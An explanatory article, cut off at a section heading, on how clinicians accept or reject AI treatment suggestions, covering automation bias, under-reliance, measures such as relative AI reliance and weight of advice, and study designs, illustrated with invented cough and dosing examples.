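# How clinicians revise AI treatment suggestions: when the AI helps, when it misleads, and how to measure the difference

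## What happens when a clinician reviews an AI treatment suggestion

Clinical decision support is software that advises a doctor, nurse or pharmacist about a particular patient before they make a decision. For decades, most of it ran on fixed rules. For example, a hospital's prescribing system compared each new order with the patient's allergies and other medicines, and showed a warning if it found a conflict. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have widened the range of advice. They take a question or a whole clinical note in ordinary language and return a suggestion, which may be a drug, a dose, a test, a referral, or an objection to the clinician's plan.

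The clinician still decides how to treat the patient. Her initial plan is what she would have done before seeing the AI's suggestion, and her final plan is what she does afterwards. Because she can dismiss an accurate suggestion or catch a dangerous one, the software's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether patients benefit. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) likewise concludes from studies of diagnosis that researchers need to evaluate the clinician and the system working together.

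### One child, three arrangements

In an invented case, a three-year-old has a cough and has had a fever for three days. The clinician hears a faint crackle on one side of the chest and chooses amoxicillin, a common antibiotic. Most coughs at this age come from viruses, which amoxicillin does not treat, but a few come from bacterial pneumonia, which can kill if untreated. The AI suggests giving no antibiotic and seeing the child again in two days. How the clinician responds depends a good deal on when and how that suggestion is presented.

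Suppose the AI uses the nurse's notes to suggest "no antibiotic, review in 48 hours" before the clinician has examined the child. She may then never consider amoxicillin, or she may consider it and decide against it. Nobody can tell which from the record, because it contains only her final plan.

Under critique, the clinician writes her plan before the AI responds to it, so its objection to the amoxicillin appears only after she has ordered the drug. Prescribing alerts have long worked this way. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with a simulated system in which an alert appeared after the user entered a prescription. The user then either removed the drug or gave a reason for overriding the alert. Critique leaves the initial plan on record, which helps show later what the AI changed. But the objection comes late, so the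 clinician may already have told the mother that her child needs an antibiotic, and taking that back is awkward.

In the remaining arrangement, the AI drafts text and the clinician approves it. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) reports that hospitals first used language models largely for clerical work of this sort, such as drafting replies to patients' messages and writing notes while recording a visit. Such text can still involve treatment decisions. If the mother writes the next morning to ask whether she may stop the medicine now that the fever has gone, the draft reply contains a treatment suggestion, even if the clinic files it under correspondence. The draft may also leave out the advice to come back if the child starts breathing fast, and the clinician then has to notice the omission.

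Timing matters because it affects the clinician's own thinking. Sánchez contrasts two habits. In one, the clinician forms a view before consulting the system, treats the output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. In the other, the output anchors her judgement and she resolves disagreement by deferring to it. He presents these as the ends of a scale, and nobody has yet measured where real clinicians fall on it. An AI that critiques the clinician's plan at least requires her to form a view first. When the AI's suggestion comes first, whether she forms her own view depends on her discipline.

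### Why a treatment is hard to mark right or wrong

The child either has pneumonia or does not, even if a stethoscope cannot always show which. Deciding what to do about the cough takes a different kind of thinking, which medical educators call management reasoning. *Management reasoning scripts* (Cook, Stephenson and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the process by which clinicians combine clinical findings, medical knowledge, preferences and circumstances to decide on treatment, further tests, follow-up visits and the use of limited resources. The paper lists the lack of a single best solution as one of the ways management reasoning differs from diagnosis.

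Goh and colleagues describe a hospital patient whose doctors find, by chance, a two-centimetre nodule in the upper part of the lung. Even if everyone agrees that it may well be cancer, the right next step depends on the patient and the health system. An immediate biopsy makes sense if the patient is unlikely to come back. A scheduled outpatient biopsy is better if the health system can be trusted to arrange one. A patient who dreads invasive procedures might have a PET scan, and one with a short life expectancy might only need repeat imaging, though waiting also carries risks.

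The child with the cough has at least three defensible plans: amoxicillin today, no antibiotic and a follow-up visit in two days, or a prescription that the mother fills only if the child gets worse. If the family lives two hours from the clinic, the follow-up visit may never happen. If the local pharmacy has run out of liquid amoxicillin, the clinician needs another drug. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* (2024), a paper on teaching prescribing, identifies patient involvement and continued monitoring as the main ways treatment decisions differ from diagnosis. People keep adjusting a treatment plan, so a judgment about it on day one may not hold on day three.

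A standard drug can still be a poor treatment plan. Cook and colleagues studied ten short videos of staged consultations. In one, the doctor immediately chose hydrochlorothiazide, a standard blood-pressure tablet, for a patient with newly discovered hypertension. They counted this among the quick, untailored responses that worked against the patient. The sample is tiny and the visits were staged, but the example shows a weakness in any marking scheme that only compares the drug with a guideline, because this doctor would have passed.

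Studies nevertheless need a reference standard for deciding which plan was right. It can be a guideline, a panel of experts or the patient's outcome, but none of these is fully reliable. Outcomes are misleading in the cough case because most children with a virus recover on any of the three plans. Experts can disagree, and *Types of therapeutic errors in the management of osteoporosis* (2022) acknowledges that it is sometimes very difficult to call a treatment decision "correct" or "best". Goh and colleagues had experts agree on scoring sheets over several rounds, then gave credit for answers that could be correct and deducted nothing for wrong ones. This is a reasonable way to handle several acceptable plans, but a harmful recommendation doesn't lower the physician's score, so the team had to look for harm in a separate, exploratory analysis.

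Clinicians often know things that the software does not, such as that the patient has a two-hour drive to the clinic or that the patient's mother had a bad experience with the same drug last winter. A refusal that looks stubborn in the record may therefore have had a good reason that nobody recorded.

### Four ways a disagreement can end

Suppose for now that the clinician wants to give amoxicillin, the AI advises against it, and a reference standard determines which of them is right.

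If the child turns out to have a virus, the initial plan was wrong and the suggestion was right. Dropping the amoxicillin is then a correction, and prescribing it anyway is a missed correction. The drug won't help the child and may cause a rash or diarrhoea.

If the child has pneumonia, the clinician's initial plan was right and the AI's suggestion was wrong. Dropping the antibiotic is then a harmful switch, because the clinician abandons a correct plan after seeing the suggestion. Keeping the antibiotic is a justified refusal.

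The clinician does not know which of these situations she is in when she decides. Researchers cannot tell afterwards from the number of accepted suggestions alone, because corrections and harmful switches both count as acceptances. They therefore count the four outcomes separately before calculating rates.

The doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) collected four studies that had recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a computer system. Clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of the four studies, by Westbrook and colleagues, the share of right answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong. These studies dealt with diagnoses and general clinical questions, so the figures do not apply directly to treatment plans, but there too an average improvement can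 include a fair number of harmful changes.

Many real disagreements fall outside the four outcomes. Both plans may be wrong. If the child has inhaled a piece of peanut, for example, neither amoxicillin nor two days of waiting will help. Both plans may also be acceptable, which is common in treatment but rare in diagnosis. Or the clinician may accept only part of the suggestion, such as by keeping the antibiotic but adding the visit in two days.

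### Automation bias and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, without adequate checking. Goddard traces the term to an experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, in which students carried out simulated flying tasks. Students with unreliable automated advice made more errors than students with no advice, and they often followed it even after the experimenters told them it was not fully reliable. Skitka's group described the bias as a mental shortcut in which people rely on automation instead of carefully seeking and weighing information themselves.

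Relying too heavily on the AI produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, the AI wrongly warns that amoxicillin will interact with a child's other medicine, and the clinician withholds an antibiotic the child needs. An omission error is failing to act because no warning came. For example, a child's notes record a serious reaction to penicillin, but the checking software misses it. The clinician, who is used to being alerted to problems, signs the order for amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

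Commission and omission errors do not correspond exactly to the four outcomes. A commission error is a harmful switch only if the clinician started with the right plan. If she had no plan, or already had the same wrong one, she did not switch. An omission error involves no disagreement, because the AI made no suggestion, so a study limited to disagreements will miss it. The risk of omission errors is greatest when the AI drafts the text and the clinician must spot what is missing.

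Lyell and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on human factors, report that some people miss a mistake even after looking at all the information they needed to catch it. Laziness or haste is therefore not always the cause, and telling clinicians to check, or requiring them to open the chart, may prevent fewer errors than expected.

Wrong automated output has led to wrong treatment. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of computer-read electrocardiograms that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the false reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients received unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The article predicted that language models would bring both commission and omission errors to treatment advice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International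 AI Safety Report*, conclude that automation bias persists with newer AI tools. They cite an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-labelled material and were less likely to fix the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The task was not clinical, but busy clinicians face a similar temptation to leave mistakes uncorrected.

Under-reliance is the opposite failing: rejecting or ignoring suggestions that are right. Goddard calls the results "errors of dismissal", and they are typically missed corrections. Refusing a suggestion carries risk because the clinician's initial plan may also be wrong. Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 alone scored about as well on management questions as physicians who were using it. Appropriate reliance means following suggestions when they are right and refusing them when they are wrong, which depends more on telling the two apart than on how much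 the clinician trusts the AI. Clinicians can fail at this by trusting too much or too little, and the same clinician can do both in one day, for example by dismissing every interaction alert in the morning and signing drafted notes unread in the afternoon.

### From prescribing alerts to language models

Clinicians override many of the rule-based alerts that came with electronic prescribing, which for years looked like under-reliance. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Many had good reasons: the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, or the clinician planned to monitor for the problem. Depending on the study, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, and between 0% and 95% for drug-interaction alerts. These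 ranges reflect differences in the hospitals' alerts and in the criteria, which each research team wrote for itself. A high override rate alone is therefore weak evidence that clinicians ignore good advice, because the software may equally be giving a lot of bad advice. However, five of the studies examined harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

Over-reliance received less attention until Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, searched 13,821 papers from healthcare, aviation and other fields and found 74 relevant ones. Most studies found that decision support improved performance overall, but they often overlooked the new errors it introduced. In the version of the review in her thesis, Goddard pooled four healthcare experiments and found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Three of the four experiments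 tested the reading of electrocardiograms, and only one, on nurses checking drug orders, came close to treatment. Participants made the same errors in 42% of cases without computer advice, against 54% with it. Many errors that look like deference to a bad suggestion would therefore have happened anyway, and only a record of the clinician's initial plan can distinguish them from errors the suggestion caused.

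Language models have since moved into the medical record. In March 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch went live with OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions with citations. Clinicians can ask it questions in ordinary language without leaving the patient's record (UTMB, 2026). In September, *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) covered a new connection between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, a widely used record system. By December, OpenEvidence was offering its integration free to whole US hospital systems, according to *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026).

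A question box of this kind can fit any of the three arrangements, depending on what the clinician asks. If she types "what should I give a three-year-old with a cough and fever?", she gets the suggestion first. If she asks whether amoxicillin is reasonable for this child, she gets a critique, and if she asks for a note to the mother, she gets a draft. She chooses the arrangement with each question, probably without realizing it.

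## How to score a clinician's changes of mind

Most measures of how clinicians revise their plans are ratios between counts of corrections, missed corrections, harmful switches and justified refusals. Two studies that use different ratios can seem to disagree even when their clinicians behaved alike.

### Two hundred cases

A hypothetical clinician treats 200 patients. For each patient, she writes an initial plan, reads the AI's suggestion, and then decides on a final plan. A panel of experts later marks every plan right or wrong.

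| Who was right at first | Cases | What the clinician did | Right final plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 115 | Kept the shared plan | 115 |
| Only the AI | 45 | Adopted 27 suggestions, refused 18 | 27 |
| Only the clinician | 25 | Adopted 10 suggestions, refused 15 | 15 |
| Neither | 15 | Kept the shared wrong plan | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 157 |

The example assumes that when the clinician and the AI were both right or both wrong, they had proposed the same plan and she didn't change it. Real cases are more complicated, but this assumption keeps the arithmetic simple.

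The clinician would have had 140 right plans on her own and finished with 157. The AI's input therefore added 17 right plans, because she corrected 27 wrong plans but changed 10 right ones to wrong ones. The AI alone would have had 160. Her review of its suggestions therefore reduced the total by 3, because she rejected 15 wrong suggestions but also 18 right ones. Someone who picked the right plan whenever either she or the AI had it would have reached 185.

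AI could raise the share of right plans from 70% to 78.5% even if its own suggestions were right more often before doctors reviewed them. A study without an AI-alone arm would show the improvement but not the accuracy lost in review.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed separate scores for the cases where the AI could help and the cases where it could mislead:

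relative AI reliance = corrections / (corrections + missed corrections)

relative self-reliance = justified refusals / (justified refusals + harmful switches)

The clinician's relative AI reliance is 27/45, or 0.6, and her relative self-reliance is 15/25, also 0.6. Someone who scored 1 on both would follow every right suggestion and refuse every wrong one. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will manage this in practice, partly because some AI errors are random and have no pattern to spot.

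Both formulas leave out cases in which the clinician and the AI started with the same answer. If both chose amoxicillin and the clinician prescribes it, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on her own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) makes the same exclusion in an experiment in which 46 lay people diagnosed illnesses as colds, influenza or dengue.

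The two rates describe how the clinician handles disagreement. Her total also depends on how often each party is right:

right final plans = both right + (relative AI reliance × only AI right) + (relative self-reliance × only clinician right)

For the 200 cases this gives 115 + (0.6 × 45) + (0.6 × 25) = 157. Suppose her two rates stay the same with a weaker AI, which is the only one right in 25 cases, while she is the only one right in 45. She again finishes with 157 right plans, but that is now 3 fewer than the 160 she would have had without the AI. The overall gain in an experiment with an artificial mix of good and bad advice is therefore a poor guide to the gain in a clinic. The rates may carry over better, though not perfectly. von Felten and colleagues found that people had more trouble adjusting their reliance when the AI's training data contained too many dengue cases.

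Reading either rate alone can mislead, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. About 200 online participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from a classifier, which was deliberately wrong on half of the reviews. When the advice came without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers took the higher figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants still accepted 28.1% of the wrong advice, almost the same share as they accepted of the right advice. They mostly kept their first answer in both cases, and their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after they saw the advice.

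Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, offers a way to separate good judgement from stubbornness. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to advice-taking by treating the acceptance of right advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. The hit rate corresponds to relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus relative self-reliance. In the standard form, with z converting a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

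discrimination (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d′ of 0 means that a person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A positive c means that the person tends to refuse advice. The clinician's hit rate of 0.6 and false-alarm rate of 0.4 give a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of 0, so she can somewhat tell good suggestions from bad and doesn't lean towards accepting or refusing them. The group averages for the hotel reviews give a d′ of about 0.04 and a c of about 0.56, so on average participants barely distinguished right advice from wrong and were markedly reluctant to take advice.

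A single combined score can rise even when a clinician gets worse at rejecting wrong advice. If the clinician stopped checking and accepted every suggestion, she would finish with 160 right plans instead of 157, but her relative self-reliance would fall to 0. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to AI advice raised a combined appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Reporting only relative AI reliance or only relative self-reliance can also mislead, because the same explanations can look like a success on one measure and a failure on the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI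 Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only pointed to important features, but they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

### Acceptance, overrides and agreement

Software logs make it easy to calculate how often clinicians accept suggestions. The invented clinician disagreed with the AI in 70 cases and then adopted its plan in 37 of them, so her acceptance rate is 53% and her override rate is 47%.

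Another clinician could have the same 53% acceptance rate by adopting 37 right suggestions and no wrong ones, which would give her 177 right plans. A third could adopt all 25 wrong suggestions and only 12 of the right ones, and finish with 127. Clinicians with the same acceptance rate can therefore end up with 37 more right plans than they would have made alone, or 13 fewer.

Reviews of overridden prescribing alerts fill only part of this gap. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, doctors overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts (78.2%). Reviewers judged 85 of the 289 overrides they examined (29.4%) appropriate. This share divides justified refusals by all refusals, so it differs from relative self-reliance. For the invented clinician, it would be 15/33, or 45%, compared with a relative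 self-reliance of 60%. A sample of overrides also cannot show whether any of the 899 accepted alerts led a doctor to drop a drug that the patient needed.

The logs can also misclassify the decision. A doctor who cancels an order to close a warning and then re-enters it has not changed her mind, but the log may show that she accepted the alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* found that many doctors who had apparently accepted an alert went on to order the same prescription again. The study therefore counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

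Agreement is an even weaker sign of influence. The clinician's final plan matches the AI's suggestion in 167 of the 200 cases, or 83.5%. But her initial plan already matched it in 130. The AI changed 37 plans, or 18.5% of the total.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers disagree about how to treat those prior matches. Ten experiments used what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the AI's advice with the final decision. On that view, the clinician over-relied on 25 of the AI's 40 wrong suggestions, or 62.5%, because the count includes the 15 plans she would have got wrong anyway. Ten other experiments used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which leaves out those 15 and gives 10 harmful switches out of 25, or 40%. The gap is wider for under-reliance, which is 18 of 160 right suggestions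 (11%) on the traditional view and 18 of 45 (40%) on the other. The remaining two experiments used a third scheme, which labels a correction "beneficial over-reliance". Readers comparing over-reliance rates across papers therefore need to check the denominator and sometimes how each paper defines the term.

Counting changed plans doesn't detect every way the AI influences a clinician. If the AI suggests the same wrong plan as the clinician, it may reassure her so that she stops looking for a better one. The AI could then have done undetected harm in some of the 15 cases where neither was right. Detecting that harm requires a control group of clinicians who take a second look at the case without the AI.

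### How far a dose moves

With doses, a clinician can meet the AI partway. Weight of advice measures how far she goes:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (suggestion − initial)

Suppose a clinician plans to give norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The AI advises 0.20, and she settles on 0.16. Her weight of advice is (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.20 − 0.10), or 0.6. A value of 0 would mean she kept her own dose, 1 that she adopted the AI's, and 0.5 that she weighted the two equally.

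The formula fails in some ordinary situations. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a psychology study that used the measure with people who have schizophrenia, gives two conditions for it to work. First, the advice has to differ from the initial answer, or the formula divides by zero. In that study, 2.33% of answers failed this condition. Second, the final answer has to lie between the initial answer and the advice. If the surprising 0.20 prompts the clinician to reread the chart, and she then lowers the dose to 0.08, her weight of advice is −0.2. A researcher who excludes negative values or sets them to zero will miss that the suggestion affected the treatment. The score can also mislead when the advice is close to the initial answer. Going from 0.19 to an advised 0.20 scores 1, although the dose has barely changed.

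Two studies of prediction measured how much weight clinicians give to advice. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked general practitioners to estimate the risk of cancer in hypothetical patients. On average, they gave equal weight to their own judgement and the algorithm's. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, the average weight was 0.44 for advice from an algorithm and 0.31 for advice from another clinician. The standard deviations were 0.36 and 0.33, about as large as the averages, so neither average describes a typical clinician. Both studies dealt with estimates of risk, and clinicians may change their answer less readily when it is a dose they have to give.

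Weight of advice by itself also doesn't measure whether the change improved the decision. If the right dose of norepinephrine was 0.20, moving to 0.16 was mostly a correction. If it was 0.10, the clinician moved 60% of the way to a wrong dose. If it was 0.16, her final dose was better than both her first plan and the AI's suggestion. The researcher has to compare how far the dose was from the right one before and after the advice, and the right dose may be uncertain. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, doctors who had the same information about a simulated patient prescribed widely different initial doses of fluids and vasopressors, the class of drugs that includes norepinephrine. They changed a dose in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's recommendation. Large and trivial changes count equally in that figure, whichever direction the dose moved.

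When nobody recorded an initial dose, researchers can compare doctors who saw AI recommendations with doctors who did not. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* made this comparison with 86 intensive care doctors and reports a difference in fluid rate of 90 millilitres an hour. A difference between groups is good evidence that the advice had an influence, but it does not show which doctors changed their planned dose, or by how much.

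### When some errors matter more

The scoring so far counts every wrong plan the same. In the example of the child with the cough, if each of the 27 corrections spared a child with a virus an unnecessary antibiotic, and each of the 10 harmful switches left a child with pneumonia untreated, few parents would accept that trade, even though the simple count is +17.

If an untreated pneumonia counts as w times as bad as an unnecessary antibiotic, the AI's input is worth 27 − 10w and the clinician's review of the AI is worth 15w − 18. When the two errors count equally (w = 1), the AI's input is worth +17 and the review is worth −3. When w is 5, the same decisions give the AI's input a value of −23 and the review a value of +57.

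The AI's input helps as long as w is below 2.7, and the clinician's review helps as long as w is above 1.2. Between these break-even points, the clinician and the AI do better together than either would alone. With equal weights, the AI alone looked best. Above 2.7, the clinician should work without the AI's suggestions, or at least without its suggestions to withhold treatment.

Such weights need a defensible source, and expert ratings are one candidate. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) had five critical care physicians rate every treatment option for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The scale ran from 1, most likely to harm the patient, to 7, most likely to help. The main results, however, count only the top-rated options as optimal, so a slightly inferior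 treatment and a dangerous one both count as failures. The team also analysed the full ratings and reached the same conclusions about the differences between groups, which makes those conclusions easier to trust.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong suggestions

In several experiments, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone, which seems to mean that they relied on it too little, yet most of the losses came from accepting wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance produces this contradiction because it mixes how often a person follows the AI with whether she follows it in the right cases.

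They separate the problems by comparing the real person with an ideal chooser. This imaginary decision-maker sees the case, the human's recommendation and the AI's, knows how likely each is to be right in such a case, and picks the better bet. The comparison uses four quantities, here in right plans out of 200:

- The baseline is the better of always following the clinician and always following the AI: 160.
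- The benchmark is the ideal chooser's score: at most 185.
- The restricted benchmark is the best possible score for a chooser who must accept suggestions at the clinician's own rate, 37 out of 70. By accepting 37 right ones and no wrong ones, this chooser reaches 177.
- The clinician's actual score is 157.

The reliance loss is the 8-plan gap between 185 and 177, and it comes from accepting too few suggestions or too many. Here the clinician accepted too few, since the perfect chooser would take 45 of the 70. The discrimination loss is the 20-plan gap between 177 and 157, and it comes from accepting the wrong suggestions. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance from the baseline to the benchmark, which is 25 plans in this example, and get 0.32 and 0.80. The two add up to more than 1 because the clinician finished below the baseline.

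Training this clinician to trust the AI more would address the smaller loss, and even if she accepted every suggestion, she would gain only 3 plans. She would benefit more from help recognising which suggestions are likely to be wrong.

However, 185 is a generous benchmark. The ideal chooser knows only the odds in each case, so it could reach 185 only if the available information always revealed who was right. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that treating every case as unique in this way overestimates what anyone could achieve, and they calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases. In the example, the true benchmark might be no higher than the baseline. Of the 33 suggestions that the clinician refused, 18 were right, so an ideal chooser with no better clues than hers would have accepted all 33 and finished with 160. On this reading, her 10 harmful switches were reasonable decisions, and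 even her 15 justified refusals were poor decisions that happened to turn out well. A count of right and wrong plans can't show whether a clinician is to blame for following a wrong suggestion, because that depends on what she could have known.

The framework scores decisions by their payoff, so researchers can also account for severity by giving some errors a larger penalty. If an untreated pneumonia counts as more than 1.2 times as bad as an unnecessary antibiotic, the clinician's refusals are now expected to do more good than harm.

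Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, none of them medical. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal chooser gained little from hearing the human's opinion, so the experiment was very unlikely to find a human-AI pair that beat the AI alone. In another, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI of roughly their own ability. They accepted its answers too often, but nearly all of their loss came from misjudging which answers to accept. In the third, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it immediately. If clinicians behave similarly, making them write a plan first may bring their overall acceptance rate closer to the ideal without making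 them better at spotting bad suggestions.

In this framework, the chooser must take either the human's recommendation or the AI's. Guo and colleagues point out that this does not suit continuous quantities. The limit matters for treatment because a clinician may choose a value that matches neither recommendation, as the one who settled on 0.16 did.

### Partial acceptance and long conversations

Clinicians often accept one part of a treatment plan and refuse another. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of AI recommendations for sepsis, recorded separately whether clinicians took up the type of treatment, the quantity and the timing. They engaged with the recommended dosage in 12 of 36 decisions, and most often rejected it because of something they knew about the patient. One participant did not really disagree with a small dose of norepinephrine but put off giving it, a decision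 that an accept-or-reject score would represent poorly.

In Sivaraman and colleagues' later experiment, partial acceptance seems to have made a large difference. They gave 228 critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases and showed some of them a single treatment recommended by an AI. This group chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following the AI. Only 26.8% of their decisions matched the recommendation exactly. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighbouring option, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan, which accept-or-reject scoring would count as a rejection. These neighbouring options were far more likely to be optimal than more distant ones.

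The researchers think the recommendation made physicians reconsider the case, and they urge others to stop sorting decisions into "followed" and "not followed". Their evidence for reconsideration is suggestive at best. The physicians did not record an initial plan, and only seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder. Physicians without AI advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and the difference from 56.3% was not statistically significant. But the finding undermines the assumption in the 200 cases that a clinician never reaches a correct plan when both their initial plan and the AI's are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' rates exclude such corrections by design, so a study that reports only those rates could miss one of the main benefits of advice.

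Language models make the scoring harder still. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that the older measures presume a single piece of advice, a clear moment of decision and a known right answer. A chatbot's reply may be right about the drug but wrong about the follow-up. After six exchanges, nobody can say which message changed the clinician's mind, or which ideas were originally hers. The paper's proposed replacements include tracking influence turn by turn, recording whether users check the AI's claims, scoring the parts of an answer separately, and measuring the edit distance between a user's draft and the final text.

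Edit distance is a poor measure of changes to a treatment plan. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds one character and may kill the patient, while polishing the follow-up paragraph can change hundreds of characters without affecting care. Scoring each part of the plan separately is more promising. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) classed the edits that nine primary care physicians made after reading AI advice as beneficial or detrimental. Very few were detrimental, and the physicians' adherence to the recommendations rose to 70.0%. In one case a physician refused the AI's advice to start levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, before a confirmatory test, but accepted suitable tests and safety checks. Nine physicians are too few to establish how common harmful edits are. A checklist of recommended steps will also usually make a longer plan look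 better unless the scoring penalises needless items. As the paper points out, a language model can freely list every test in the textbook, whereas physicians ration tests and referrals.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, so that a user over-relies if she relies on the model and does not get the result she wanted. This makes sense for a recipe or a piece of code. But some patients do badly even on the best available treatment, and this definition would count their doctors as over-reliant for following good advice.

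Raees and Papangelis's review raises a more basic doubt about the experiments behind these measures. It covers 22 experiments, of which 20 recruited novices and almost half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so missed corrections received less attention. Most also assumed a fixed right answer and treated each piece of advice separately, but a clinician may use the same software for years and learn, correctly or not, when to believe it. If eight of the invented clinician's ten harmful switches came in her last fifty cases, after she had stopped checking, her relative self-reliance over all 200 would still be 0.6.

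## Study designs that separate the AI's contribution from the clinician's

To credit the AI with a correction, researchers have to know what the clinician would have done without it. They can never observe this directly, because once a clinician has read a suggestion, it may influence the decision, and a patient who has had one treatment cannot return to their earlier condition to try another. Study designs differ in what they use in place of the missing observation.

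### Decide, see the suggestion, decide again

The simplest substitute is the clinician's own first answer. She writes a plan, reads the AI's suggestion and then writes a final plan. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. The design costs little to run because each clinician serves as her own comparison, and it lets researchers count all four outcomes case by case. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial mainly about diagnosis, some clinicians used an AI as a second opinion. Their scores for the next steps in care rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

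However, the clinician read the suggestion and also looked at the case again before making her second plan. She may have noticed a penicillin allergy in the notes without help from the software.

Suppose clinicians begin with 100 wrong plans and fix 30 of them after seeing the AI's suggestions. A control group reviews 100 wrong plans for similar cases without suggestions and fixes 12. The AI then accounts for 18 corrections, and a study without the control group would overstate its contribution by two-thirds. The control group is also needed to measure harm. If clinicians spoil 9 of 100 right plans after seeing the AI's suggestions and 4 of 100 when they review their plans without them, the AI accounts for only 5.

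Reconsidering a diagnosis does not always improve accuracy. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students had to think of alternatives to their own diagnoses. They kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases, and when they changed it, they were as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Practising doctors may do better. But if the students had also received AI advice, researchers without a control group would have attributed to the AI corrections and errors that the students would have made without it.

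Clinicians who are only asked to check their answers have less reason to think again than clinicians who learn that somebody disagrees, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of the advice itself. Researchers could add a third group who learn that the AI disagrees but not what it proposes. Suppose clinicians fixed 12 of 100 wrong plans when asked to check their answers, 20 when told only that the AI disagreed, and 30 when shown its advice. Of the 18 extra corrections with AI advice, 8 would come from the warning and 10 from the content of the advice. A hospital might then get almost half the benefit from software that only flags doubtful plans.

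Writing a plan first may also make the clinician more attached to it, so the results may not apply to software that gives its suggestion at the start. The design works only if participants follow the order. In *From Tool to Teammate*, all six participants who did not follow the study instructions were in the group meant to consult the AI second.

Some researchers separate the decisions made with and without the AI by weeks. In *AI-driven early detection of severe influenza in Jiangsu, China*, clinicians assessed cases alone, waited four weeks, and then assessed them in a new order with the AI's risk scores. The gap makes it harder for clinicians to remember their first answers. But every clinician used the AI in the second round, so any improvement from what they learned in between is credited to the AI. Having half of them start with the AI would balance this out.

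### Parallel groups with and without AI

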